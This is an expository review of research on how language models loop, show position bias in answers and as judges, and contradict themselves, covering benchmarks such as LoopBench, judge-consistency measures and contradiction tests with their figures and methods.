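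The paper prints one example item for each of its seven tasks, and three of them are faulty. In one, the model must give the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct decimals are 700 zeros. A model that uses one token per digit would exceed the 500-token threshold for a loop by writing them out.

In another item, the task is to find the shortest path across a four-dimensional grid, one step at a time, avoiding every point whose coordinates add up to a multiple of three. Each step changes that total by one, so the path cannot get past a total of three, and no solution exists. In the third item, 16 logicians stand in a square grid of numbers, and each can see the other numbers in their row and knows the row's total. According to the puzzle, none of them can work out their own number for 35 rounds, but they could all do it immediately by subtraction.

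Impossible puzzles can still show whether a model gets stuck, and a good model should notice that they have no answer. But a loop on an impossible puzzle is weak evidence of how the model handles solvable ones, and the published loop rates combine both kinds of puzzle.

*LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, April 2026) introduced a second, unrelated benchmark called LoopBench to test a remedy for loops. It has 500 long prompts. In 300 of them, the model has to extract the names of people, places and organisations from news transcripts and list them in a fixed format. In the other 200, it has to draft an interpretation of a story, correct it, expand it and repeat the cycle. The temperature is zero and the output limit is 2,500 tokens.

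A response counts as a loop if at most 20% of its tokens are distinct, a standard compression program can shrink it to 12% of its size or less, and it is at least 2,480 tokens long. Requiring all three avoids some false alarms. The multiplication table meets the first condition, with about 8% distinct symbols, but it is far too short to count as a loop.

Xu and colleagues tested a remedy for looping on two very small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama3.2-1B. Without the remedy, the models looped on 93.5% to 100% of the prompts. In one published example, a model listing the names in a report about a Chinese balloon named a series of US government departments and then repeated "U.S. Air Force Academy" until the end of its output. The remedy removes repeated text from the stored context that the model draws on as it writes, and it reduced the loop rate to between 1.3% and 2.7%.

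This is convincing evidence that the remedy works on these prompts. It is of little use for estimating how often models loop in general, because Xu and colleagues designed the prompts to cause loops. The story prompts include an instruction to keep going, so a model that writes until it reaches the limit is partly following that instruction.

### How settings change the loop rate

A model's loop rate can differ greatly between temperatures. On the January LoopBench, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on 92% of items at a temperature of 0.1, 62% at 0.6 and 19% at 1.0. The researchers also sampled from a larger set of tokens at the higher temperatures, so temperature may not account for the whole drop. The rate did not fall steadily for every model. Phi-4-reasoning looped on 53%, 41% and 48% of items at the same three temperatures.

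The five-branch example shows why temperature matters. At temperature T, the software raises each probability p to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

p′ᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

At a temperature (T) of 1, the model has a 30% chance of starting again and a 14% chance of taking each branch. The chance of starting again rises to 48% at T = 0.5, 90% at T = 0.2 and 100% at T = 0. A higher temperature therefore gets the model out of the loop, but even at T = 1 it has only a 14% chance of taking the right branch. Pipis and colleagues found that this makes the output longer. At T = 1, their trained model needed an average of 67.4 steps, where a perfect learner would have needed 24.6.

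*Lempel-Ziv Penalty* (Ginart, Kodali and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers generally recommend a temperature of at least 0.5 to 0.7 for open reasoning models. Loop rates at temperature zero therefore overstate how often users see loops at the recommended settings. They still matter to programmers who need the same output every time, for example when debugging.

Many systems also use penalties to discourage repetition. A repetition penalty lowers a token's score by the same amount whether it has appeared once or many times, while a frequency penalty grows with each appearance. In long reasoning, a frequency penalty eventually suppresses common tokens that the model needs. With a frequency penalty and a temperature of zero, QwQ-32B repeated one token until the penalty forced it to switch, then repeated the next one.

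Ginart and colleagues tested QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-14B on maths and science questions with a 24,000-token limit. The repetition penalty worked better than the frequency penalty, but loop rates still reached about 4% at low temperatures. Their own penalty, which targets long sequences the model has recently used, almost eliminated loops without lowering accuracy. They expect it to do worse when the user wants repetition, as with the 100 letters.

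A repetition penalty can also replace a loop with a different fault. When Lazaridis and colleagues raised the penalty to 1.30 on one Gemma 4 model, 22 of 30 attempts to write a Rust program ran to the output limit with increasingly broken code. The penalty discouraged commands the model had already used, so the model started to invent others in their place. A loop detector might pass such an output because it contains less exact repetition. Duan and colleagues applied a penalty of 1.1 to the open models and Pipis and colleagues applied none, which is one more reason not to compare their rates directly.

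A test can detect a loop only if the required number of repetitions fits within its output limit. Under the rule that Pipis and colleagues use, a repeating paragraph of 500 tokens has to appear 20 times, which takes 10,000 tokens, so a test with a limit of 2,048 tokens could never detect it. Longer limits can also expose other failures. Lazaridis and colleagues reduced loops in the Gemma 4 models by editing a few internal components. When they then allowed longer outputs, most of the remaining failures in the two larger models were ones where the model spent thousands of tokens revisiting and rephrasing a fact that it could not recall. Exact matching can miss this because the wording keeps changing.

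### Loops hidden in accuracy scores

A model stuck in a loop usually runs out of tokens before it gives an answer, which lowers its accuracy score just as a wrong answer would. A developer who sees only the score might try to improve the model's maths instead of fixing the looping.

Yang and Hou avoid this by recording, before they score anything, whether the response hit the limit and whether it contained a final answer. Qwen's unfinished responses all came from competition maths. On multiple-choice science questions with the same limit of 2,048 tokens, every response contained a final answer.

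A response that hits the limit is not necessarily looping. With a higher limit, DeepSeek's models finished all five answers that had been cut off, three of them correctly, so these answers seem to have run out of space rather than repeated endlessly. Nobody can check the unfinished Qwen responses for loops, because the study did not keep their full text. Evaluators who want to find loops in ordinary benchmarks should save complete outputs and run a loop detector on those that reach the limit.

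None of these studies mentions a public ranking that tracks loops as developers release new models. The January LoopBench covers the most models, but its commercial ones include 2025 releases such as Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The April LoopBench covers only two small open models. Lazaridis and colleagues tested a newer family, Gemma 4, but they used their own prompts, so their rates cannot be compared with those from either LoopBench.

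## Position bias: when order changes the answer

Position bias occurs when the order of the input changes the answer. Detecting it requires running the same question at least twice with its parts rearranged, whereas a program can detect a loop from a single output. Researchers first discussed the problem in connection with search engines, whose users may choose a result because of its place on the page rather than its relevance.

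### Four kinds of order

Order can change a model's answer in at least four settings. A model answering a multiple-choice question may be affected by the order of the options, and an LLM judge comparing two answers may be affected by which comes first. When a model works from a long input, such as 20 documents of which only one contains the answer, the position of that document can matter. When a judge scores a single answer using a rubric, the order in which the rubric lists and describes the score levels can matter.

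These settings need different tests. Multiple-choice questions and document searches have a known right answer, so a tester can move it to different positions and measure whether accuracy changes. When a judge compares two poems, there may be no right answer, and the tester can only check whether the same poem wins in both orders. Rubric scoring involves only one answer, so the tester can only rearrange the scale. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats scoring as a multiple-choice question in which the score levels are the options. If each of the four settings counts as one form of position bias, a benchmark for a single setting has a content coverage of 25%.

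### Does bias in one setting predict bias in another?

Li, Li and colleagues (*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, 2026) tested eight models for position bias in both multiple-choice options and documents. For the options, they used MMLU and placed the correct answer at A for every question, then at B, C and D. For the documents, they used 500 questions in each language and put the document with the answer first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or last among 20. In both tests, they measured the gap between each model's accuracy at its best and worst positions.

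The table shows this gap in percentage points, averaged over English, Chinese, Arabic and Spanish. The models ran without their extended reasoning modes, although the multiple-choice prompt asked them to think step by step.

| Model | Gap on options | Gap on documents |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.4 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.8 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 9.6 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.5 | 3.2 |
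| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.6 | 2.2 |

A model's position bias on answer options poorly predicts its bias on documents. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, has the largest gap in both, but the rest of the ranking changes. DeepSeek-V4 has the smallest gap on options and one of the larger gaps on documents, while GPT-5.2 has the smallest gap on documents and a middling one on options. The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.34, and it drops to zero without Qwen3-1.7B. Position bias also varies by language. In Chinese, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 20.8 points with the position of the correct option but only 2.7 points with the position of the document.

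Some of the differences on documents are probably chance. The gap between the best and worst positions can't be negative, so random variation pushes it above zero. If a model's correctness changed at random on 10% of the questions between any two positions, a gap of two or three points over 500 questions would not be unusual. GPT-5.2's 20.8-point gap on Chinese options is far too large to explain this way.

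The bias also follows a different pattern in each setting. With answer options, accuracy was generally highest when the correct answer came first. With documents, most models did better when the answer was near the beginning or end than in the middle. This second pattern is called "lost in the middle", after a 2024 paper that found drops of more than 20 points in GPT-3.5.

Even within multiple choice, the gap depends on the prompt. On English questions, Qwen3-1.7B had a gap of 5.1 points when asked to think step by step, and 56.9 points when given five solved examples and asked for an immediate answer. Li and colleagues suggest that the examples can introduce their own bias, for instance if the correct letters are unevenly distributed. Written reasoning usually reduced the gap, but with five examples, GPT-5.2's gap rose from 2.2 points without it to 8.1 with it.

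Li and colleagues conclude that models with extended reasoning are almost immune to position bias. They base this on DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4, whose accuracy in reasoning mode was nearly the same across positions. They also examined 65 document-based questions where reasoning helped DeepSeek-V3.2. In about two-thirds of them, the model had become better at reconciling conflicting documents or finding the most relevant one.

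Order can still affect a model's answers when its accuracy is the same at every position. The model could get 80% of questions right at each position, but a different 80% each time. To detect this, a tester has to compare the answers question by question.

Tamba (2026), in *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, presents a tool that runs each question with its answer options in every possible order, or 24 runs for four options. Tamba argues that the usual method, a single reshuffle, mixes position bias with random variation. An easy test can also make a biased model look unbiased, which is the ceiling effect in the title, because a model that knows almost all the answers has few chances to fall back on position.

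### Three measures for judges

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, define three measures that together separate position bias from noise. Repetition stability measures how often a judge returns its most common verdict when it receives an identical prompt several times:

RS = (1/N) × Σⱼ (maxₖ cⱼₖ / nⱼ)

Here N is the number of prompts, nⱼ is the number of runs of prompt j, and cⱼₖ is the number of those runs that ended in verdict k. A score of 1 means the verdict never changed between runs of the same prompt.

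Position consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge reaches the same verdict in both orders:

PC = (pairs with the same verdict in both orders) / n

Here n is the number of pairs. If the judge makes a definite choice each time, the flip rate is 1 − PC.

Preference fairness measures whether the inconsistent verdicts lean towards one position. Let p be the number of inconsistent pairs that favour the first position and r the number that favour the second. The raw score is

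PF_raw = r × r/(r + p) − p × p/(r + p)

Shi and colleagues then rescale it to run from −1, for a judge that always picks the first answer, to 1, for one that always picks the second. A score of 0 means no overall lean. With two answers, the formula reduces to something much simpler:

PF = (r − p) / n

Suppose that two judges, X and Y, each receive 100 pairs of answers in both orders, and that each flips on 30 pairs. Both have a position consistency of 0.70. On the pairs where it flips, Judge X picks whichever answer comes first on 24 and whichever comes second on 6, so its preference fairness is (6 − 24)/100 = −0.18. Judge Y splits 15 to 15 and scores 0. By the exact McNemar test, chance would produce a split as uneven as Judge X's about once in 700 tests, so Judge X has a directional bias.

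Judge Y may simply be noisy, which the tester can check by running the 100 pairs again in the same order. If about 30 verdicts change, random variation is enough to explain the flips. If almost none change, order does affect the verdict, but in different directions on different pairs. For example, Judge Y might favour the first answer on coding questions and the second on essays.

Repetition stability (RS) can be high even when a judge is quite noisy. If 30 of 100 verdicts change on a second run, those pairs score 0.5 and the other 70 score 1, for an average of 0.85. In general, with two possible verdicts and two or three runs, the share of verdicts that differ between any two runs is 2 × (1 − RS).

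### What the studies of judges found

Shi and colleagues applied these measures to 15 judges, all from 2024 or earlier, and collected more than 150,000 judgements. One set of answers came from MT-Bench, which has 80 questions in eight categories such as writing and maths. Each judge compared answers from 30 models with Vicuna-13B's and had to choose a winner. The other set came from DevBench, a test of software development. Judges compared each model's answers with a human's and could declare a tie.

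GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo resemble X and Y. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o had a position consistency of 0.76 and GPT-4 Turbo had 0.75. GPT-4o's preference fairness was −0.12, meaning it favoured the first answer on about 18% of pairs and the second on about 6%. Its repetition stability rounded to 1.00, so noise explains almost none of its flips. GPT-4 Turbo had almost no overall lean (0.02), and its stability of 0.94 implies that about 12% of its verdicts would change on a rerun. Noise could account for around half of its flips, although the stability figures come from a smaller sample of pairs.

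A judge's position bias can change with the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost none on MT-Bench (0.01) but favoured the second answer on DevBench (0.22). GPT-4 was also balanced on MT-Bench but favoured the first answer on DevBench. Correcting a judge by a fixed amount is therefore risky, because the same correction may not suit another task. Some judges also became much less consistent when choosing among three answers instead of two. GPT-3.5 Turbo's consistency fell from 0.70 to 0.34, while GPT-4o's fell from 0.76 to 0.68.

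Lech Mazur (2026) released a dedicated position bias benchmark for newer judges in April 2026. Each item contains two lightly edited versions of the same story, and the judge compares them in both orders. It also rates them on a scale from 1 to 7 and can decline to pick a winner. Among pairs where the judge made a definite choice both times, the median model switched its choice when the order changed on 45%. GPT-5.4, at its high reasoning setting, had the highest rate at 66%. A judge choosing at random would switch on about half of the pairs, so noise alone is a poor explanation for GPT-5.4's rate.

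On average, the judge models picked the first story 63% of the time and rated a story 0.26 points higher when it came first. Mistral Large 3 was an exception and gave higher ratings to the second story. A single model with a 45% flip rate that picked the first story 63% of the time would favour the first story in about 79% of the pairs where it flipped, much like Judge X.

A model can get a low flip rate on this benchmark partly by making fewer definite choices. Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro had the lowest rate, 20%, but only 55% of its pairs counted. Mazur considers ByteDance's Seed2.0 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 the best performers because they had low flip rates and made definite choices on more of the pairs.

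GPT-5.4's result also limits the claim that reasoning eliminates position bias. Li and colleagues tested reasoning on questions with a right answer, which a model can work out and then look for in the list. A model comparing two versions of a story has no right answer to work out. Xu and colleagues found a similar limit when their judges scored stories and summaries. Raising the reasoning effort of the open model GPT-OSS-20B from low to medium reduced its bias on stories, but raising it to high increased the bias slightly.

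*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), a small study, measures noise in the verdicts of two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. Each judge compared each of 29 pairs of answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair differed from the most common verdict for that pair. This disagreement was concentrated in a minority of the pairs. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but the least stable pair reached 56%.

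Yagubyan also reports that "response A" won most runs on 21 of the 29 questions (72%) with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and interprets this as a bias towards the first answer. But response A was always GPT-4o-mini's own answer, and Yagubyan acknowledges that the judge may have favoured it for that reason. The study also randomised the order between runs, so some of the apparent noise may come from the order. The 72% is therefore weak evidence of position bias, and the 13.6% can't be attributed to noise alone.

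### Are flips harmless when the answers are almost identical?

Mazur's stories differ only by light edits. If two versions are equally good, either verdict is acceptable, and it might not matter that position decides between them. Shi and colleagues found that judges were more consistent when one answer was clearly better than the other, which appears to support part of this objection.

However, some of the relationship between the quality gap and position consistency is built into the calculation, because they estimated the gap from the judges' own verdicts. They calculated a model's win rate against the fixed opponent, counting each flip as half a win, and took its distance from 50% as the gap. A judge that flips on every pair produces a win rate of 50% and so a gap of zero, however different the answers really are. In general, the gap cannot exceed half of the position consistency.

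Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino, in *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering* (2025), provide better evidence because they controlled the difficulty of the choice. They gave five models 7,609 Italian questions, each with one correct answer and one plausible wrong answer, in both orders. The easiest version included a passage containing the answer, a harder version left the passage out, and the hardest offered two answers that were both irrelevant to the question. Position bias was almost absent when the passage was included and grew steeply as the choice became more uncertain.

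The objection is therefore right about the 45%, which applies only to very close comparisons. A judge choosing between a correct and an incorrect answer should change its choice far less often when the order changes. Mazur has not tested longer stories either. He argues that people seem less affected by order than these models, but a study he cites is about questions with two response options, which is a different task from comparing stories.

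The flips can still distort a comparison. Suppose two models are equally good, so Judge X's 70 consistent verdicts split 35 to 35. If one model's answer always comes first, it also wins the 24 pairs on which Judge X favours the first position, and the total is 59 to 41. The other model would look clearly worse because of its place in the prompt. With Judge Y, the result would be 50 to 50. Directional bias adds up over many close comparisons, while noise tends to cancel out. Developers often need to compare two similar versions of a model, whose answers are likely to be close.

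Judges also flip when people see a difference between the two options. Labruna and colleagues tested pairs of long answers that human raters had scored differently, and pairs of online arguments of which only one had changed the reader's mind. They found that the effect was especially strong in these subjective tasks. Because people preferred one option in each pair, a judge that flips disagrees with them in one of the two orders.

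Mazur's judges could also have answered "No clear difference." That would have been better than picking the first story in both orders, which gives two contradictory answers even if the stories are equally good.

### Score levels and criteria in a rubric

Xu and colleagues tested six open models as rubric judges on stories, summaries and chatbot answers. They listed the levels of a 1-to-5 scale in ten orders, with each score appearing twice in each position. A judge without position bias would therefore pick each position 20% of the time, even if it gave mostly high scores.

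On the summaries, GPT-OSS-20B picked the first position 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. Gemma-3-27B picked the first 11.5% of the time and the last 31.4%. GPT-OSS-120B was close to 20% for both. All the judges received the same prompts, so the direction of the bias depends on the model. Changing the scale did not remove the bias, but for most judges it was weakest on scales of three or five points and stronger on scales of two or nine.

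When a rubric asks for several scores at once, such as coherence, fluency and relevance, the order of the criteria can also affect the scores. In 58 of 60 tests, the score for a criterion depended significantly on its position in the list. Qwen3.5-9B's average score for one criterion changed by 0.80 points on the five-point scale. GPT-OSS-120B showed the least bias on the order of score levels, but its scores still shifted by an average of 0.25 to 0.30 points when the order of the criteria changed. As with options and documents, low bias on one kind of order doesn't guarantee low bias on another.

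These shifts can change which answer ranks first. Xu and colleagues ranked four answers to each prompt, first with the scores in their normal order and then with an average over the ten orders. The top answer changed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the dataset. Some of these changes may be broken ties, since a judge using one fixed order gives mostly whole-number scores and several answers can share the top score. Even GPT-OSS-120B changed its top answer on 21% to 38% of prompts, so a general lean towards one position doesn't fully explain the rate.

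### What swapping and averaging repair

The standard remedy for a judge that compares two answers is to run both orders and count the pair as a tie unless the same answer wins both times. This removes the advantage of coming first in the example of the two equal models. Judge X gives a model 59 wins when its answers come first and 41 when they come second, an average of 50. Choosing the order at random for each pair would have much the same effect on the total with half as many judgments, but each verdict could still depend on position.

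If a judge changes its verdict when the two answers swap places, the swap doesn't show which answer is better. A judge that changes its verdict on 45% of pairs would leave almost half of the comparisons undecided.

Combining the judge's probabilities instead of its final verdicts can recover some of this information. Suppose a judge gives an answer a 90% chance of being better when it comes first and 40% when it comes second. The two verdicts conflict and produce a tie, but the average probability is 65%, which still favours that answer. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared averaging over a judge's probabilities with taking its most likely verdict or score. Averaging was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases, some of which involved judges that scored one answer at a time.

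This method has less information to use when the judge writes out its reasoning first. Wang and colleagues found that reasoning concentrated the probability on fewer verdicts. When GPT-4o reasoned before picking the better of two answers, it put almost all of the probability on a single verdict.

Repeating a comparison with the answers in the same order corrects only for noise. In Yagubyan's study, a majority vote over 11 runs matched the result of all 50 runs with 95% probability on average. But if a judge always picks the first answer, all 50 runs in the same order will give the same biased verdict. Setting the temperature to zero also reduces noise, though one of Yagubyan's judges still split evenly on one question. Temperature made no real difference to the rubric bias that Xu and colleagues measured.

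Rubrics need to be run in several orders because their scales have more than two levels. Averaging over ten orders brought the judges' scores significantly closer to human ratings in eight of twelve comparisons, mainly for judges with a strong bias. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. For the judges that benefited, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement from ten, and five gave about 85%. Running the normal order ten times gave only 8%.

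Changing the prompt was less effective. When Xu and colleagues told the judges to ignore the order of the scores, the bias stayed about as strong. Giving the judges two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced it by about a third.

None of these methods corrects an error that stays the same in every order. If a judge favours the longer answer whether it comes first or second, its position consistency is perfect and averaging the two verdicts changes nothing.

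## Contradiction: when a model disagrees with itself

A model contradicts itself when it makes two claims that cannot both be true. For example, it may change its answer because the options were reordered. Models also contradict themselves when the order stays the same, sometimes within a single answer.

### The forms of self-contradiction

The simplest case is two incompatible claims in one answer, such as May's sales being 40 units in the first paragraph and 60 in the last. A model can also answer the same question differently when it is worded differently. Or it can reverse an earlier claim later in a conversation without any objection or new information from the user, which distinguishes this from sycophancy.

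Sometimes a model's reasoning does not support its answer. For example, the reasoning might show that train B arrives first, but the answer names train A. *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (2025) uses an LLM judge to look for a subtler version, in which a model guesses in its reasoning and then presents the guess to the user as carefully worked out. Finally, a model can reject its own output when asked to check it. It might rewrite a sentence to make it funnier and then, in a new conversation, deny that it is.

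Missing a contradiction in the input is a separate failure. If a user's notes give conflicting dates for a meeting and the model repeats one of them, the model has not contradicted itself, because it has made only one claim.

### Testing without an answer key

If two answers cannot both be true, at least one is wrong, and a tester can know this without knowing which. Suppose that A and B differ in size, and that a tester asks a model to compare them in two separate conversations. There are four possible results:

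| "Is A larger than B?" | "Is B larger than A?" | Visible without an answer key | Correct answers if A is larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Contradiction | 1 of 2 |
| No | No | Contradiction | 1 of 2 |
| Yes | No | Consistent | 2 of 2 |
| No | Yes | Consistent | 0 of 2 |

Let c be the share of pairs on which the model contradicts itself, and w the share on which it is consistent but wrong. A contradictory pair contains one wrong answer and a consistently wrong pair contains two, so the error rate over all the questions is

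error rate = c/2 + w

Without an answer key, the tester can measure c but not w, so c/2 is only a lower bound on the error rate. A model that gets every comparison backwards never contradicts itself, yet all its answers are wrong. That is twice as many errors as a model that answers Yes to everything and contradicts itself on every pair. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that is perfectly consistent but places every country at the North Pole and gives each an area of one square metre.

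Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, ran this kind of test on 15 models from 2024 and 2025. They generated 4,834 pairs of questions on topics such as film release dates and the locations of places. If the two things being compared are equal, No is the correct answer to both questions, so they used a language model to discard pairs that were not true opposites.

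They asked each question ten times and flagged a pair only if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the answers leaned the same way, toward Yes or No, as the model's answers to similar questions. Calculating the difference in accuracy doesn't require an answer key. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of Yes answers to the two questions, and every response is a Yes or a No, the difference is |p₁ + p₂ − 1| whichever question has Yes as its correct answer.

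In one flagged pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the Ajay River in India with Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It denied that the river was south of the salt flat in 198 of 200 responses, and denied that the salt flat was south of the river in 126 of 200. In the printed examples, it reasoned correctly from the hemispheres on the first question, but on the second it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

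GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of flagged pairs, 13.49%. The rate was 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget. The rule is strict, so these figures exclude contradictions that appear only on occasional runs. Even so, when the researchers collected many more responses from the eight models with the lowest rates, only 76% of the flagged pairs stayed flagged on average.

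Some contradictions appear only when more than two answers are compared. If a model places A before B, B before C and C before A, no two of these claims conflict, but all three can't be true. Lin and colleagues asked 12 models to compare every pair in a set, then estimated the share of each model's answers that would have to be reversed to give a consistent order. On a set of 20 ancient dates, this ranged from 9.5% for DeepSeek-R1 to 83.7% for DeepSeek-V2. These figures are upper bounds, because finding the smallest number of reversals takes too much computation. In their test on family relationships, DeepSeek-R1's answers made one person both a great-grandfather and a grandmother.

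### From chatbots to logical rules

Early datasets came from chatbot research. Dialogue NLI (2019) and DECODE (2021) contain sentences and conversations labelled for contradiction, and researchers used them to test whether a program could recognise contradictions. The datasets do not measure how often a particular chatbot contradicts itself.

BECEL, a 2022 benchmark by Jang and colleagues, tested whether models' answers followed rules of logic. One rule, negation, says that a model should give opposite answers for texts with opposite meanings. Mündler and colleagues then used contradictions to find made-up facts, which they called self-contradictory hallucinations. They had a model continue the same Wikipedia text twice and checked whether the continuations conflicted. If they did, at least one was false, so the researchers did not have to look up the fact.

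Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency in Language Models*, surveyed research on consistency from 2019 to 2025 and found no agreed definition of the term. Some studies define it narrowly, some broadly and some not at all, and some of the definitions contradict each other. The survey covers logical consistency, moral consistency and agreement with a source document. Most studies relied on automatic scoring alone, and the overwhelming majority used English. Novikova and colleagues cite seven recent benchmarks and note that they typically cover particular types of consistency or a limited range of tasks. Readers therefore need to know which type a benchmark measures to interpret its "consistency" score.

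### Rewordings with fixed answers

Conflicts between answers are easiest to detect when only a few answers are allowed. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) takes this approach in CRTBench, which has 350 families of questions, each with a base question and four rewordings. The model must answer "Yes", "No" or "Cannot be determined". One base question gives the rule "if it is raining, the ground is wet", adds that it is raining, and asks whether the ground is wet. A rewording replaces the rule with its contrapositive, "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". A family counts as consistent only if the model answers all five questions correctly.

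GPT-5.4-mini, without extra reasoning, answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly but was consistent on only 60.3% of families. Requiring all five answers in a family to be consistent explains little of this gap, since independent errors at a rate of 1.1% would still leave about 95% of families consistent. The model was least consistent on contrapositives (72.4%), while changing a sentence to the passive voice had almost no effect (98.7%). Ambiguity about what "No" means in reply to questions like "Is the ground not wet?" is a minor factor, since GPT-5.4-mini reached 94.6% on rewordings of that kind.

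High reasoning effort raised GPT-5.4-mini's consistency to 85.4%, but the larger GPT-5.4 stayed at 86.6%. GPT-5.4 improved from 50% to 94% on nested negations but fell from 92% to 20% on questions about "all" and "some". It fell because it wrongly answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of those 250 questions.

CRTBench uses an answer key, so its score mixes contradiction with ordinary error. A model that gave the same wrong answer to five equivalent questions would fail the family without contradicting itself. On "all" and "some", though, most of GPT-5.4's 40 failed families contained conflicting answers. The counts by question type imply that at most five consisted entirely of "Cannot be determined", which leaves at least 35 with a contradiction.

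### When do two free-text answers conflict?

Most people do not restrict a model to three possible answers, and it is much harder to decide whether two pieces of ordinary text conflict. The first problem is making sure both questions mean the same thing. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to paraphrase questions from four benchmarks. It kept a paraphrase only if GPT-4.1-mini classified the meaning as unchanged and a second program classified each version as implying the other. Human reviewers checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed that the questions matched in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset.

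That is a good result for single pairs, but a set of several paraphrases is more likely to include an error. If 4% of paraphrases were faulty and each question had five, about 18% of the sets would contain at least one faulty paraphrase. Faghih and colleagues report that stricter checks did not change their conclusions.

The study tested 13 models, none newer than 2025. Paraphrasing usually changed average accuracy by no more than five points, but some models had conflicting results on up to 47% of the paraphrase sets. For factual questions, however, the study compared grades ("Correct", "Incorrect" or "Not attempted") instead of the answers themselves. If a model dates a bridge to 1931 in one answer and 1947 in another, and both are wrong, both are graded "Incorrect" and the contradiction is missed. If it answers correctly once and declines to answer the next time, the grades differ although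 the model has not contradicted itself. The 47% therefore measures unreliable performance, and the true rate of contradiction could be higher or lower.

Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, compared the answers directly. They took 30 answers to each original question and 30 to versions with an irrelevant sentence in front. They then used a small model, Qwen3-8B, to check whether answers were equivalent. This method would catch the two dates for the bridge. But answers can differ without conflicting. For example, "Paris" and "France" are both true answers to "Where is the Louvre?"

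Across 16 models, stable answers were more likely to be correct. In pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer to simple arithmetic problems, the correct answer was more stable about 92% of the time. On high-school statistics, the figure was only 60%, compared with 50% by chance, so stability there is almost no evidence that an answer is correct.

*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) checks whether the probabilities a model assigns to related statements obey logical rules, instead of comparing texts. Models scored poorly on negation, and larger models often did worse than smaller ones on chains of implication.

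Contradictions within a long answer are even harder to detect, because nobody knows in advance which two sentences to compare. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced PatternEval in *Beyond Correctness*. It is a set of 2,415 prompts with images that measures contradiction and three other faults. They count a contradiction only if the conflicting claims concern the same thing under the same conditions and the answer leaves the conflict unresolved. An LLM judge, Seed-2.0-Pro, applies this definition.

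Twenty-five models were tested, each with and without extended reasoning. The judge found contradictions in 0.75% of GPT-5.5's answers without reasoning and 0.14% with it. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rates were 1.18% and 0.44%. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, contradicted itself in 27% of answers without reasoning and 34% with it.

The differences between the leading models are too small to trust. GPT-5.5's rates correspond to about 18 answers and three answers. Wang and colleagues compared the judge with human annotators on 2,500 other responses, and the annotators agreed with only about 54% of the contradictions it flagged. Another judge, Hy3, was correct about 99% of the time when it flagged leaked reasoning and 49% when it flagged a contradiction. Judges had disagreed on many of these responses, so the percentages may not apply exactly to PatternEval. The models' rates also apply only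 to prompts that tend to provoke faults.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a contradiction. *RankJudge* (2026) tests judges on conversations with deliberate flaws, including an assistant that contradicts one of its earlier turns. One suggested flaw is to call something "the primary factor" and later "one of several factors". Both statements can be true, since the primary factor can be one of several, though a reader may well feel that the assistant has changed its position.

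### Writer against checker

In *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023), a model first writes a response to a request and then answers Yes or No to whether the response met the request. In the simplest version, a Yes counts as consistent, so a model that always answers Yes would get a perfect score. The paper adds random variation to the task to address problems with this simple definition.

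Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, built a larger set of such tests. They drew questions from five benchmarks and asked ten models to name the concept behind each, which produced 491 concepts, such as Bayes' rule. In one of the 12 tests, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, and then has to answer its own question. Other tests ask it to write an example of the concept, or an answer with a flawed explanation, and then to assess what it wrote. Chance agreement differs between tests, so they adjust each score:

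adjusted agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Scores are corrected for chance, so on a yes-or-no test, where chance agreement is 50%, observed agreement of 75% gives a score of 0.5. Over 3,951 trials, models were good at confirming a single valid example they had written (0.89 on average) and worse at confirming a list of examples (0.60).

A low score does not show whether the model erred when writing the example or when checking it. In one trial, Gemini 2.5 offered the six-yard line on a football pitch as an example, listed its attributes, and then denied that the example had all of them. If the list was wrong, the model caught its own error, as a developer would want from a system that reviews its own work. A high score can also come from a habit of approving, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated this habit from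 consistency.

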